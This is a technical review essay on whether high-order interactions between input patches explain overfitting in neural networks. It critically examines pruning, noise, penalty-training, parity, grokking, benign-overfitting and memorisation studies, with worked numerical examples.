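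The pictures with large cancelling effects overlap only partly with those on which the network has a high loss. This is expected, because large effects can cancel and still leave a comfortable margin. Pictures with cancelling effects and a low loss would be the most interesting for diagnosis, because their loss does not indicate a problem. If the network failed more often on slightly altered versions of these pictures than on altered versions of other pictures with the same loss, the interactions would provide information that the loss does not.

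The lower layers, which process the picture first, largely determine which pictures are confusing. The higher layers and the network's architecture matter much less. Two networks with different lower layers usually have entirely different confusing pictures, even if they perform equally well. Zhang and colleagues connect this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which the theory of shrinking noise also draws on.

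Two networks trained on the same data have difficulty with different pictures, which suggests that chance in a network's starting point decides much of the outcome. This complicates the link to overfitting, because if cancelling high-order interactions were a response to peculiar pictures, such as blurred or mislabelled ones, both networks should have difficulty with the same pictures. The interactions may still fail to generalize to new pictures, but they would then vary more between networks than between training samples, and collecting cleaner data might do little to remove them.

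The result also limits what one can learn about a picture from a single network, because calling a picture confusing describes how that network handles it. If 10% of the pictures were confusing for each of two networks and the two groups were independent, 1% of all the pictures would be confusing for both, or about 5% of those confusing for at least one. To find pictures that are difficult in themselves, a researcher would have to look for those that confuse many networks.

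Zhang and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on separate sets of 1,000 pictures, which is the closest the study comes to the missing control. However, they compared the average order of the interactions on each picture, not whether individual interactions appeared in both networks. Two networks can have the same average order on a picture without sharing any interactions, so these pairs give no baseline for the reference-network test.

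### Spikes in a different higher-order quantity

Outside the Shanghai group, Roberts, Zapata-Carratalá and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Structures in Deep Learning*, looked for signs of overfitting in groups of pictures instead of groups of patches. They took the network's scores for all classes on 5,000 pictures, before conversion to probabilities, and replaced each positive score with 1 and each negative score with 0. A 1 marks a class as plausible for a picture according to the network's scores. They measured the similarity of a group of pictures by counting the classes that are plausible for all of them.

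For example, one picture may have positive scores for cat, dog and cow, a second for cat, dog and fox, and a third for cat and fox. The first two have a similarity of 2 because they share cat and dog, while all three together have a similarity of 1 because they share only cat. Adding a picture to a group can lower the similarity but never raise it. There are far too many groups to check them all, so Roberts and colleagues built larger groups step by step from the most similar smaller ones. They kept only similarities above 3 and tracked the averages for groups of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 pictures through training.

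The experiments used two small networks, a ResNet with about 11 million parameters and a vision transformer with about 3 million, on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A vision transformer processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The start of overfitting was defined as the point at which test loss begins to rise, which was around epoch 15 for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. Just before that point, the similarity rose sharply for a few epochs in all groups of more than two pictures, but not in pairs. The transformer had several spikes in similarity on CIFAR-100. The ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet had a weak spike at the start of overfitting, visible only in groups of ten or more, and several stronger ones later.

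Roberts and colleagues conclude that a network reorganises its scores as it begins to overfit. Greater confidence alone cannot explain the spikes, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number leaves their signs unchanged. Adding the same constant to every class score could explain them, because it can turn many zeros into ones without changing any of the probabilities. If the share of positive scores rose from 30% to 40%, independently for every picture and class, the expected number of common classes would rise by a factor of about 1.8 for pairs and about 32 for groups of twelve. The exact factors would differ for groups chosen for their similarity, but a shift that hardly shows in pairs could still look like a spike in large groups. Subtracting each picture's average score before taking the signs would test this explanation.

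The spikes do not directly measure interactions between patches. A network could classify every picture by a single patch and still show them, because they depend on which classes it rates as plausible for many pictures at once. They are, however, an independent hint that measures involving many elements can detect the start of overfitting when pairwise measures do not. Roberts and colleagues call the results preliminary and ask whether they extend to larger models and datasets. A single run can also have several spikes, which makes it hard to say in advance which one should count as the warning.

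## What happens when interactions are added, removed or suppressed

All the experiments in this section come from Quanshi Zhang's group and its collaborators. Besides observing networks during ordinary training, they have made networks overfit on purpose, disturbed trained networks, subtracted interactions from the output, deleted parameters, and trained networks to avoid interactions of certain orders.

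If researchers make a network overfit and its high-order interactions grow, they have shown that overfitting produces such interactions. To show that the interactions cause overfitting, they have to change the interactions and then measure the losses.

### Training on wrong labels

Zhou and colleagues found stronger high-order interactions in overfitted networks that had learned from wrong labels. An advantage of this method is that the source of the overfitting is known, since a network can fit a wrong label only as an exception.

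An exception for one mislabelled picture needs a high order to avoid changing the answers for other pictures. Suppose a rule switches the answer to the wrong label whenever certain patches look as they do in the mislabelled picture, and each patch looks that way in 20% of all pictures, independently of the others. A rule with two patches would apply to 4% of the pictures, or 2,000 out of 50,000, and would make many correct answers wrong. A rule with six patches would apply to about three pictures, and one with eight would most likely apply only to the mislabelled picture.

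The eight-patch rule would apply to only about one new picture in 390,000, so a network could memorise hundreds of such exceptions and make hardly any additional errors. High-order interactions can therefore be a sign that a network has memorised exceptions without being the reason it fails on new pictures.

After the same number of epochs, two networks may also be at different stages of the same learning process, which complicates the comparison between them. The overfitted networks learned low-order interactions more slowly, and Zhou and colleagues report that a network often first represents a high-order pattern as a mixture of low-order ones. Comparing the networks at equal training loss would reduce this problem.

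### Noise in the parameters or in the picture

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the parameters of three trained image classifiers and recalculated the interactions. In the other, they left the network unchanged and used a standard method to add adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to mislead a network, to the input image. In both experiments, interaction strength changed most at middle orders, and the change grew with the amount of noise.

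They describe these changes as newly emerged interactions, but they calculate them as the difference between the effects before and after the noise is added. An effect of 0.5 that the noise destroyed therefore counts as much as an effect of 0.5 that it created. The result shows where interactions changed, but some of those changes may be interactions that were lost.

Almost any irregular disturbance would probably also produce a peak at middle orders, because there are so many sets of middle size. If the noise had only shrunk every output by 10%, every interaction would have shrunk by 10% too, and the change would have had the same falling shape as the original interactions. The experiment therefore shows that the disturbance was irregular, but it provides little evidence about overfitting.

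Adding random noise to a network's parameters is not overfitting in the usual sense. The noise is likely to raise the loss on both training and new pictures, so the gap between the two losses need not widen. Cheng and colleagues use noise as a stand-in for overfitting because they expect overfitted interactions to behave like noise on most training pictures. In their main results, they report how the noise changed the interactions, but not how it changed the test loss.

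The second experiment is even less relevant to overfitting, because it alters the pictures but leaves the network unchanged, so the amount of overfitting stays the same. The paper's formula moves each pixel in the direction that raises v, the log-odds of the true class, whereas an attack would move it the other way. Either the sign is a mistake, or the altered pictures were easier for the network to classify.

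Even if damage always created middle- and high-order interactions, it would not follow that all such interactions come from damage. A healthy network might have middle-order effects with a total strength of 10, and noise might add another 10. Half of the damaged network's total would then come from damage, but someone who saw only the total could not separate the two parts. The experiments show that an ordinary disturbance can raise the total without further training, which adds another possible explanation for a high total. Storing parameters at low precision also adds small errors to them and might have a similar effect.

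### Subtracting the interactions that fail to recur

The technical report of May 2025 comes closer to testing the causal claim. Zhang and colleagues took a network's output on each input, subtracted every salient interaction that did not recur in a reference network trained on the test data, and calculated the loss from what remained. They did this for four image classifiers trained on Tiny-ImageNet, one trained on bird photographs, and four language models.

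The gap between training and test loss narrowed considerably, mainly because the training loss rose while the test loss hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues present the losses as curves and give no figures in the text, so the numbers in this example are invented. If the training loss were 0.10 and the test loss 0.80, the subtraction might raise the training loss to 0.60 and leave the test loss at 0.80. The gap would fall from 0.70 to 0.20, but the predictions on new pictures would be no better.

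This supports part of the claim, because the subtracted interactions helped the network on its training pictures but not on the test pictures, as one would expect if it had memorised the training pictures. But if the interactions also harmed predictions on new pictures, subtracting them should have lowered the test loss, because when their effects only partly cancel, the remainder varies from picture to picture and raises the average loss. The test loss hardly moved, which suggests either that the remainder was small on test pictures or that the subtraction removed about as much useful evidence as harmful noise.

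Subtracting interactions tends to make the output smaller, but that does not explain why the training and test losses move closer together. If the log-odds are 6 on training pictures and 2 on test pictures, halving both widens the gap between the losses from 0.12 to 0.26 and more than doubles the test loss. The interactions that failed the test must therefore differ from a random share of all interactions.

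The result is nevertheless partly circular, because the test data determine which interactions to subtract. The surviving interactions are those that the network under study, A, shares with the reference network, B. A learned from the training pictures and B from the test pictures, so exactly one of the two networks has learned from any given picture. If the networks have the same design, and the training and test sets are random samples of equal size, swapping the names of the networks turns the training case into the test case. The surviving interactions must therefore follow the same pattern on both kinds of picture.

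Keeping only shared interactions therefore makes the training and test pictures more alike, whatever caused the other interactions to fail. Any remaining gap can come only from the sizes of the surviving effects, which come from A alone, and from the many small effects that Zhang and colleagues leave in the output. The symmetry does not determine whether the training loss rises or the test loss falls, so the observed changes in loss are a real finding.

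The selection also uses the test labels, because network B learned them. Most of B's effects on test pictures therefore probably favour the true class, so requiring the same sign in both networks will tend to keep A's helpful effects and discard its misleading ones. This should have lowered the test loss, so it is more surprising that the loss hardly changed.

Researchers could remove the circularity by training A on one set of pictures and B on a second, then measuring the loss on a third set that neither network has seen. The published experiment selects interactions by recurrence, so it does not test whether order itself matters. To test that, researchers could subtract all interactions of order 4 and above, whether or not they recur.

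### Deleting parameters

Pruning deletes parameters from a trained network. In September 2026, Li and colleagues pruned two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, which they had trained on CIFAR-10. They deleted more and more parameters without retraining and measured at each step how much of the original interaction strength was preserved. An interaction counted as preserved if it was still salient in the pruned network and had the same sign. They classed orders 1 to 3 as low and orders 4 to 10 as high.

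Accuracy stayed at about 92.1% at first, then collapsed.

| Stage | Parameters deleted, ResNet-56 | Parameters deleted, VGG-19 | Accuracy | Low-order strength preserved | High-order strength preserved | Cancellation ratio of the removed interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | up to 14.6% | up to 59.8% | about 92.1% | 82% | 30% | 0.96 |
| End of second phase | 39.7% | 77.4% | about 10.3% | 10% | 1% | 0.75 |

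With ten classes, an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. In a third phase, the researchers deleted up to 50.2% of the parameters of ResNet-56 and 99.2% of those of VGG-19, but accuracy was already so low that it could not fall much further.

In the first phase, the networks lost about 70% of their high-order interaction strength, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed level. This is evidence that the lost interactions were redundant. If they had been reducing accuracy on new images, accuracy should have risen when they disappeared.

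A cancellation ratio of 0.96 makes the steady accuracy less surprising, because the removed effects mostly cancelled each other on the intact image. The pruned network's output equals the original output minus the removed effects, plus any new effects and any change in the size of the preserved ones. If the output hardly changes, either the removed effects nearly cancel or the new effects and changes to preserved ones make up for them. High cancellation and steady accuracy are therefore partly the same finding.

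By the end of the second phase, nearly all the original interactions count as removed, including the low-order ones, which cancel less. The ratio therefore falls to 0.75, close to that of the original network as a whole.

The way interactions are calculated also makes high-order ones more likely to disappear after pruning. Suppose that pruning changes the output on each masked picture by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that an interaction counts as salient above 0.1. An effect of 0.3 would then fail to survive in about 2% of cases at order 2, 31% at order 6 and 40% at order 8. Some high-order interactions would therefore disappear first even if the pruned network treated complicated and simple patterns alike. Li and colleagues extracted interactions from the original and pruned networks together, in a way that favours matches, which probably reduces this problem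 but doesn't remove it.

The preserved share also leaves out any new interactions that replace the lost ones. Random changes to the parameters altered interactions mostly at middle orders, and pruning changes the parameters too. A pruned network that keeps 30% of its original high-order strength may also have gained new high-order interactions, and could even have more in total than before. Li and colleagues define a category for such emerging interactions and expect them to be mostly noise, since no training has taken place. If many of them appear while accuracy stays at 92%, one set of cancelling effects has replaced another and the network has not become simpler.

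Training loss would be more informative here than test accuracy, which can't by itself distinguish memorised interactions from interactions that never mattered on any image. If pruning removes what the network memorised first, the training loss should rise before the test loss does, and the gap between them should narrow.

### Deleting single modules

Li and colleagues also removed single modules from ten larger networks: four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three ResNets and three vision transformers. They either skipped one block of layers or deleted a random 3% to 15% of the hidden features throughout the network. They counted a module as sensitive if removing it raised the test loss by more than a threshold.

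| Module removed | Low-order strength preserved | High-order strength preserved | Cancellation ratio of the removed interactions | Generalisable strength removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insensitive | 70% | 15% | 0.92 | 10% |
| sensitive | 40% | 10% | 0.80 | 35% |

High-order interactions lost most of their strength in both cases, 85% in one and 90% in the other. These losses are so similar that they hardly indicate whether a network has been harmed. The loss of low-order strength is a much better indicator. These figures are averages, and the low-order figure for sensitive modules varied by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

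The thresholds differ widely between networks, from 0.25 for the largest vision transformer to 1.00 for the middle-sized one. If removing a module raised the test loss by 0.5, the removal would count as harmful in the first network and harmless in the second. A rise of 0.5 lowers the geometric mean probability of the right answer by 39%. Removing an insensitive module therefore does less damage than removing a sensitive one, but the damage can still be substantial.

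Li and colleagues conclude that removing low-order interactions that do not cancel directly causes the damage. However, they deleted parameters rather than the interactions themselves, and both the interactions and the loss then changed. Since the output is the sum of the interactions, any large change in the output must appear in some of them. It is informative that the change appeared at low orders, but this is not separate evidence of a cause.

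In the last column of the table, "generalisable" has a different meaning. Retraining such large networks on test data was impractical, so Li and colleagues used existing networks as references. ResNet-56 and VGG-19 served as references for each other, a vision transformer for the larger ResNets, and a ResNet for the vision transformers. The networks in each pair had largely the same training pictures, so an interaction would pass the test if both networks had memorised the same mislabelled picture in the same way. An interaction that only one design can learn would fail, however well it held on new pictures.

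Li and colleagues also used this test to set the boundary between low and high orders. They put it after order 3 because nearly all the interactions that passed had orders 1 to 3. Their finding that low-order interactions generalise better therefore follows partly from how they defined "low". An independent check would apply the same boundary to networks that were not used to choose it.

### Training networks for low, middle or high orders

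The most direct intervention is to change the interactions during training. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (December 2025) describes how to do this by adding two penalties to the training loss. It also compares overfitting between the resulting networks, which an earlier version presented at the ICLR conference did not do.

Both penalties use the difference between a network's outputs on two masked versions of a picture. Let S₁ be a random set of visible patches that makes up a share r₁ of the picture, and let S₂ be a larger set that contains S₁ and makes up a share r₂. The difference is

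Δu(r₁, r₂) = the average of v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) v(S₁) over many such pairs of sets.

The factor r₂/r₁ removes what the patches contribute separately. For example, let each of ten patches add 0.1 to the output, with no joint effects. With seven patches visible the output is 0.7, with all ten it is 1.0, and Δu is 1.0 − (10/7) × 0.7 = 0. Anything other than zero comes from patches acting together, or from the output on the fully masked picture. (The factor is undefined when r₁ is 0, so that case needs a convention of its own.)

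The researchers calculate Δu for every class and turn the results into probabilities. The encouraging penalty, L⁺, is the usual classification loss applied to these probabilities, and it rewards the network for recognising the class from joint effects in the chosen range. The suppressing penalty, L⁻, rewards the network for spreading the probabilities evenly over the classes, so that these effects carry no information. The full training loss is

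L = ordinary classification loss + λ₁ L⁺ + λ₂ L⁻,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. Low-order networks had L⁻ on the range from 0.7 to 1, middle-order networks had L⁺ from 0.3 to 0.7, and high-order networks had L⁻ from 0 to 0.5. The penalties in use had strength 1.

"Order" in this paper is the number m of other patches visible around a pair, which can be related to the AND effects used elsewhere. The joint effect of the pair is the sum of all AND effects that contain the pair and otherwise only visible patches. This sum includes the AND effect of the pair alone at every m. With ten patches, an AND effect of order 5 that contains the pair is included only if three specific patches among the other eight are visible. This happens in 2% of the contexts at m = 3, 36% at m = 6 and all of them at m = 8. Suppressing interactions in large contexts therefore acts against high-order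 AND effects.

Cancelling effects can average to zero in this measure, though. In the earlier example, there is an effect of +3 among patches A, B, C and D and one of −3 among A, B, C and E. For the pair A and B, these average to zero at every context size, because D is visible without E as often as E is visible without D. They still show up for the pair A and D. A network can have strong interactions in large contexts without the large cancelling effects that the Shanghai group associates with overfitting, and it can also have those effects without strong interactions in large contexts.

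The penalties are not precisely targeted either. According to the paper's derived weights, when there are many patches, only about 30% of the suppressing penalty for low-order networks falls on the intended range, and the rest falls on smaller contexts. The measured interactions still shifted as the researchers had planned.

### What happened to the losses

The table shows results for two image classifiers on two datasets. The paper gives the training losses and the gaps, and adding the two gives the test losses.

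| Dataset and network | Gap, low-order | Gap, ordinary | Gap, high-order | Test loss, low-order | Test loss, ordinary | Test loss, high-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.384 | 0.580 | 0.761 | 0.477 | 0.584 | 0.765 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.396 | 0.507 | 0.614 | 0.455 | 0.509 | 0.616 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 1.66 | 2.76 | 2.88 | 1.85 | 2.78 | 2.91 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.75 | 2.98 | 3.35 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 3.36 |

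In all four rows, the gap is smallest for the low-order network and largest for the high-order one. Unlike in the subtraction experiment, the test loss also changed, and was 11% to 34% lower in the low-order networks than in the ordinary ones. This is the best evidence so far that reducing complex interactions during training can improve predictions on new pictures, at least as measured by loss.

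The low-order networks fitted their training images less closely, with training losses between 0.059 and 0.226, compared with 0.002 to 0.016 for ordinary networks. The high-order networks had the same training losses as ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and slightly higher losses on Tiny-ImageNet (0.027 against 0.016 for AlexNet, and 0.011 against 0.006 for VGG-16). These figures do not support the researchers' description of high-order networks as the best at fitting.

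Final test accuracy, by contrast, hardly differed between the kinds of network. The researchers discuss this for small networks trained on tables of data. In the same discussion, they describe the high-order network's accuracy on held-out data as levelling off at a low value. They attribute the similar accuracies to two effects that balance out, since low-order networks generalise better and high-order networks fit better.

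The low-order networks were probably less confident, which may also explain their lower test loss, since confident mistakes increase the loss more. Applying temperature scaling to all the networks before comparing their test losses would show how much of the difference remains.

The penalty may also help for reasons unrelated to order. Researchers calculate it by showing the network masked pictures throughout training, and the suppressing penalty discourages confident outputs. Both often reduce overfitting by themselves. A fair comparison would use an ordinary network with another form of regularisation, such as stronger weight decay, adjusted until its training loss matches the low-order network's. If the low-order network still had the lower test loss, order would be the more likely reason.

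The researchers made the high-order networks by suppressing joint effects in small contexts, not by adding complex interactions to an intact network. Losing simple evidence can raise the test loss even if the complex interactions stay the same. For example, if the margin falls from 4.6 to 1.5 and the residue keeps a standard deviation of 2, the error rate rises from about 1% to about 23%.

An experiment that compares several penalty strengths could help with both problems. The researchers varied λ₁ and λ₂ between 0.1 and 10 to show that stronger penalties change the interactions more. If the loss gap also changed with each increase in penalty strength while the training loss stayed about the same, the case that order plays a causal role would be considerably stronger.

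### Attacks and hidden image regions

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* also compares the networks' accuracy under adversarial attacks. The attack changes an input in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss, and keeps the total change within a limit. The table gives the accuracy on attacked inputs, in percent, for two small networks with different numbers of layers, trained on census records and on a second tabular dataset called Commercial.

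| Trained for | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercial, 5 layers | Commercial, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low orders | 42.4 | 44.7 | 29.8 | 28.9 |
| no particular order | 38.2 | 39.3 | 27.0 | 25.9 |
| middle orders | 15.9 | 18.1 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| high orders | 7.3 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 20.6 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the differences are far larger on the census data. Low-order networks were only slightly more robust than ordinary ones, whereas high-order networks did much worse on that data. This fits the idea that answers based on complex interactions are easier to disrupt, but also the simpler idea that the high-order networks lacked the low-order evidence that would have protected them. An attacker chooses the worst change, so poor results under attack do not imply poor results on ordinary new data.

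High-order networks scored higher on a measure of how much a network relies on the overall structure of a picture. The researchers hid parts of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet pictures in two ways. Random masking hid scattered regions and broke up the object's shape, while surrounding masking hid only the edges of the picture and left the centre whole. The measure was the difference in accuracy between the two, over many amounts of masking. High-order networks were much more accurate with surrounding masking than with random masking. Low-order networks did about equally well with both, or better with random masking. Middle-order and ordinary networks fell in between.

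If the measure is right, suppressing complex interactions makes some objects harder to recognise, because recognising them depends on how their parts fit together. But a large difference between accuracy under surrounding masking and accuracy under random masking can also come from doing badly on randomly masked pictures. A network with an accuracy of 30% under random masking and 55% under surrounding masking scores higher than one with 55% under both, although it is no more accurate under either. The high-order networks probably do badly under random masking, since their training rewarded them for being unsure when half or more of the picture was hidden.

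### Penalising what two networks do not share

Suppressing whole orders of interactions removes useful complex interactions along with useless ones. In preliminary follow-up work, Li and colleagues instead train two networks at the same time from different random starting points and penalise the interactions that the two do not share. The method uses only training pictures, so it avoids the circularity of selecting interactions by their behaviour on test data.

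When VGG-16 and AlexNet were trained on Tiny-ImageNet and then pruned, the networks trained with the penalty kept their top-five accuracy (the share of pictures whose true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes) at higher pruning ratios than those trained without it. This shows that the penalty makes networks easier to prune. Testing whether it also makes them generalise better requires comparing their test loss and loss gap before pruning with those of networks trained with some other regularisation of similar strength.

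The penalty mainly suppresses interactions that depend on a network's random starting point. Because both networks learn from the same pictures, they can also share interactions that reflect accidents of that sample. For example, if both learned the dark edge of the leopard photographs, they would share the interaction that encodes it, and the penalty would leave it in place.

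## Tasks where complex interactions generalise, and memorisation that does no harm

Suppressing complex interactions is a sensible way to reduce overfitting only if the useful patterns are simple. On some tasks the useful patterns are complex, and a network that solves such a task perfectly must have large high-order effects that cancel each other out, which the Shanghai group associates with overfitting.

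### The parity of a string of bits

Parity is the question of whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. For three bits x, y and z, the function that gives 1 for odd and 0 for even is

x + y + z − 2(xy + xz + yz) + 4xyz.

Each product equals 1 only if all its bits are 1, so if masking a bit means setting it to 0, the coefficients are the AND effects on the string 111. Each pair has an effect of −2, because its two single effects add up to 2 but the output must be 0. The set of three has an effect of +4, because the single and pair effects add up to −3 but the output must be 1. The positive effects add up to 7 and the negative ones to −6, so the total is 1 and the cancellation ratio is 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92. The rule is still right for every string and doesn't depend on the quirks of any training sample.

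A set of k bits has an effect of (−2)^(k−1), so each additional bit doubles its size and reverses its sign. The table shows the result for strings containing only ones. Orders of 4 and above count as high, as in Li and colleagues' pruning study.

| Bits | Positive effects | Negative effects | Largest effect | High-order share of the strength | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | −6 | 4 | 0% | 0.92 |
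| 5 | 61 | −60 | 16 | 46% | 0.992 |
| 7 | 547 | −546 | 64 | 83% | 0.999 |
| 9 | 4,921 | −4,920 | 256 | 96% | 0.9999 |

With OR effects, the rule for recognising the sky needs only one effect, but they help much less here. For three bits, the smallest total size is 7. One description that reaches it has an AND effect of +2 and an OR effect of +2 for all three bits, and an effect of −1 for each single bit. The cancellation ratio is still 0.86. For n bits, the AND and OR effects of the full set must have a combined size of at least 2^(n−1), because the effects of smaller sets cannot produce the product of all n bits. With nine bits, that is at least 256 at the highest order, for an output of 1.

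### Networks that learn parity

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, trained networks with three hidden layers to compute the parity of 50-bit strings. There are about 10^15 such strings, so almost every test string was new. When each weight started randomly at +1 or −1, multiplied by a scale shared across its layer, the networks learned the rule and applied it to new strings. Test accuracy fell as the researchers added more random noise to these starting values. Other discrete choices, such as drawing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2, failed.

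A typical string of 50 bits has 25 ones. If the network's output on it and on all its masked versions were exactly 0 or 1, the largest AND effect would be about 17 million and the total size of the effects about 4 × 10^11, and neither would be a sign of overfitting.

An overfitted network could have lower-order interactions than a network that correctly computes the parity of 50-bit strings. About 30 bits are usually enough to tell 10,000 random strings apart, so a network could memorise the labels of that many training strings without using the other 20 bits. It would fail on new strings, because the parity of 50 random bits can't be predicted from only 30 of them. Using higher interaction order as a sign of overfitting would then identify the wrong network as overfitted.

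Abbe and colleagues also give reasons to think such rules are hard for ordinary networks to learn. They prove that a two-layer network with starting weights of ±1 can learn the full parity perfectly in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. For normally distributed starting weights, which are far more common in practice, they prove for one type of loss that accuracy stays close to chance unless training takes exponentially long. Even when only k of d bits matter, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d^(k−1), according to earlier work they cite. With 100 bits, that is about 100 examples if two bits matter and a million if four do.

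### Generalisation that arrives late

Some networks fit their training data, do badly on test data for a long time, and then start to generalise if training continues. Researchers call this grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) describes it in networks learning the parity of two relevant bits among 400, three among 100 or four among 50. Under ordinary gradient descent, the test error stayed flat for a long time before it dropped.

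*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) takes one explanation from Merrill and colleagues, in which two parts of the network compete. A dense part memorises the training examples using many units, and a sparse part computes the rule. If the dense part also depends on more bits than the rule does, the order of the interactions should fall when the network starts to generalise, which would fit the Shanghai group's view. But the expected order depends on the task. When the rule uses four bits, a network that has learned it has an interaction of order 4, which is already high by the cut-off of Li and colleagues.

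Some networks learn a joint rule without such a delay. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 runs on modular multiplication (multiplying two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number) generalised late. But in 15 runs on the parity of three bits among 20, 30 or 40, test accuracy passed 95% at the same time as training accuracy. According to the paper, a delay occurs only when the memorising solution has much larger weights than the general one, which was not the case for parity. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), however, reports a delay on sparse parity in a different set-up. Varying the learning rate fourfold changed the time until generalisation about fourfold, but changed the size of the weights at generalisation by only about 3%.

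These results make it harder to use training phases as a warning of overfitting. During the plateau, the network has overfitted by any of the usual measures, but it generalises with more training. Stopping as soon as the loss gap opened would have prevented this.

### A rule and its exceptions in the same network

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used half of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong answers. They then tested the networks on pairs with correct labels.

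Even with 80% of the training labels wrong, the networks had learned the rule, although this was largely not visible in their outputs. A network that solves this task typically represents numbers as waves, so that the weights of each hidden unit rise and fall regularly as the number goes from 0 to 112. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave for each unit. The filtered network was almost perfect on the test pairs, while the discarded part mainly reproduced the wrong labels. Sorting whole units into useful and memorising ones worked less well, because both functions were spread over the same units.

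Interaction order could not have separated the useful patterns from the memorised ones either. If each number is one input part, the highest possible order is 2, and both kinds of pattern need it. The rule needs it because one number alone gives no information about the sum's remainder, and an exception for one particular pair needs it because it depends on both numbers.

Early in training, the networks also fitted the wrong labels somewhat faster than the correct ones. Liu and Lu saw the same on MNIST digits with a three-layer network. Both experiments used the entire training set for every step, which is unusual for image classifiers. Still, they show that networks do not always learn general patterns before exceptions.

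### Fitting noise exactly and still predicting well

In the same experiments, making the network larger first worsened its test accuracy and then improved it. In this pattern, called double descent, test error falls as a model grows, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. According to *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), the peak in test error also occurs as training time or the amount of data changes. Wrong labels make the peak higher, as *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) also notes.

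Fitting more noise can do less harm, even in a linear model. In this example, the 100 training values are pure noise with variance 1, so the best prediction is always zero. The model has D irrelevant features, all independent and normally distributed. When D is greater than 100, many sets of weights fit the noise exactly, and the model uses the one with the smallest weights. The table gives the average squared error that the fitted noise adds to a new prediction.

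| Number of features, D | Fits the training data exactly | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 0.11 |
| 50 | no | 1.0 |
| 90 | no | 10 |
| 110 | yes | 11 |
| 200 | yes | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | yes | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | yes | 0.01 |

With 110 features, the model has little choice and needs large weights, which disturb every prediction. With 10,000, it can spread each piece of noise over thousands of tiny weights, whose contributions nearly cancel on new data. (The first fall in error is missing from the table because the example contains nothing to learn.)

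Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues proved in 2020 that this happens in linear regression, for the exact fit with the smallest weights, under explicit conditions on the data. Roughly, a few strong features must carry the useful pattern, and the rest must be weak and far more numerous than the training examples. For instance, if one useful feature has a variance of 1 and 10,000 irrelevant ones have a variance of 0.0001 each, the model learns about 99% of the useful feature's effect from 100 examples. If every irrelevant feature also had a variance of 1, it would learn only about 1%.

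*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends this result to other ways of measuring the size of the weights and to data that need not be normally distributed. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) covers classifiers that add a constant to their score, which requires extra conditions, and these are strictest when labels are noisy. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023) shows that a two-layer network can fit noisy labels for two-bit parity and still generalise. The network first fits the wrong labels and does about as badly as guessing on new data, but its predictions on new data become nearly optimal later in training.

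Almost all proofs that overfitting can be harmless in neural networks require each example to have many more dimensions than there are examples, as *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out. That paper studies data with a fixed number of dimensions, where fitting noise exactly is harmful. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers and the training set has 50,000 pictures, so the image classifiers in the Shanghai group's experiments do not meet the usual condition. The proofs therefore do not establish that overfitting is harmless in those networks.

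A model can have a large generalisation gap even when its predictions could not be improved. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers data in which some labels are wrong, so even the best possible model has an error rate of q. A model that fits all its training labels has a training error of zero, so its gap is at least q. If q is 10%, the best possible model that fits those labels still has a gap of at least ten percentage points. If we attribute that gap to the model's interactions, it would be wrong to conclude that they make its predictions worse.

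Harmless noise would also fail the reference-network test. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that replacing one training example can noticeably change a model of this kind, mostly in directions that hardly affect its average error. Two such models trained on different samples would therefore differ in many effects, which a researcher would class as non-generalisable. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted the interactions that failed to recur, the test loss hardly changed, as one would expect if much of what they removed was harmless noise.

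### Rare pictures worth memorising

Memorisation can also be useful. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models a dataset as a mixture of many kinds of example, a few common and most rare. A learner can do well on a rare kind only if its training data includes an example of it. When there is exactly one, the learner cannot distinguish it from a mislabelled example of a common kind, so it has to memorise both to do well on the rare kinds.

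Suppose 5,000 rare kinds of picture each make up one in 50,000 pictures, or 10% of all pictures together. In a training set of 50,000, about 1,840 of these kinds would appear exactly once. They account for 3.7% of new pictures, so a network that did not learn from single examples could lose up to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy. Memorising a wrong label lowers accuracy much less if it affects only pictures that closely resemble the mislabelled one.

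Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real pictures. They measured how strongly a network memorises a training picture by taking the probability that the network classifies it correctly when trained with it, and subtracting the probability when trained without it. The difference is close to 1 if the network can classify the picture correctly only by having seen it. To estimate this for all pictures at once, they trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, giving each network a random 70% of the training data. They also used these networks to estimate how much each training picture helps with each test picture.

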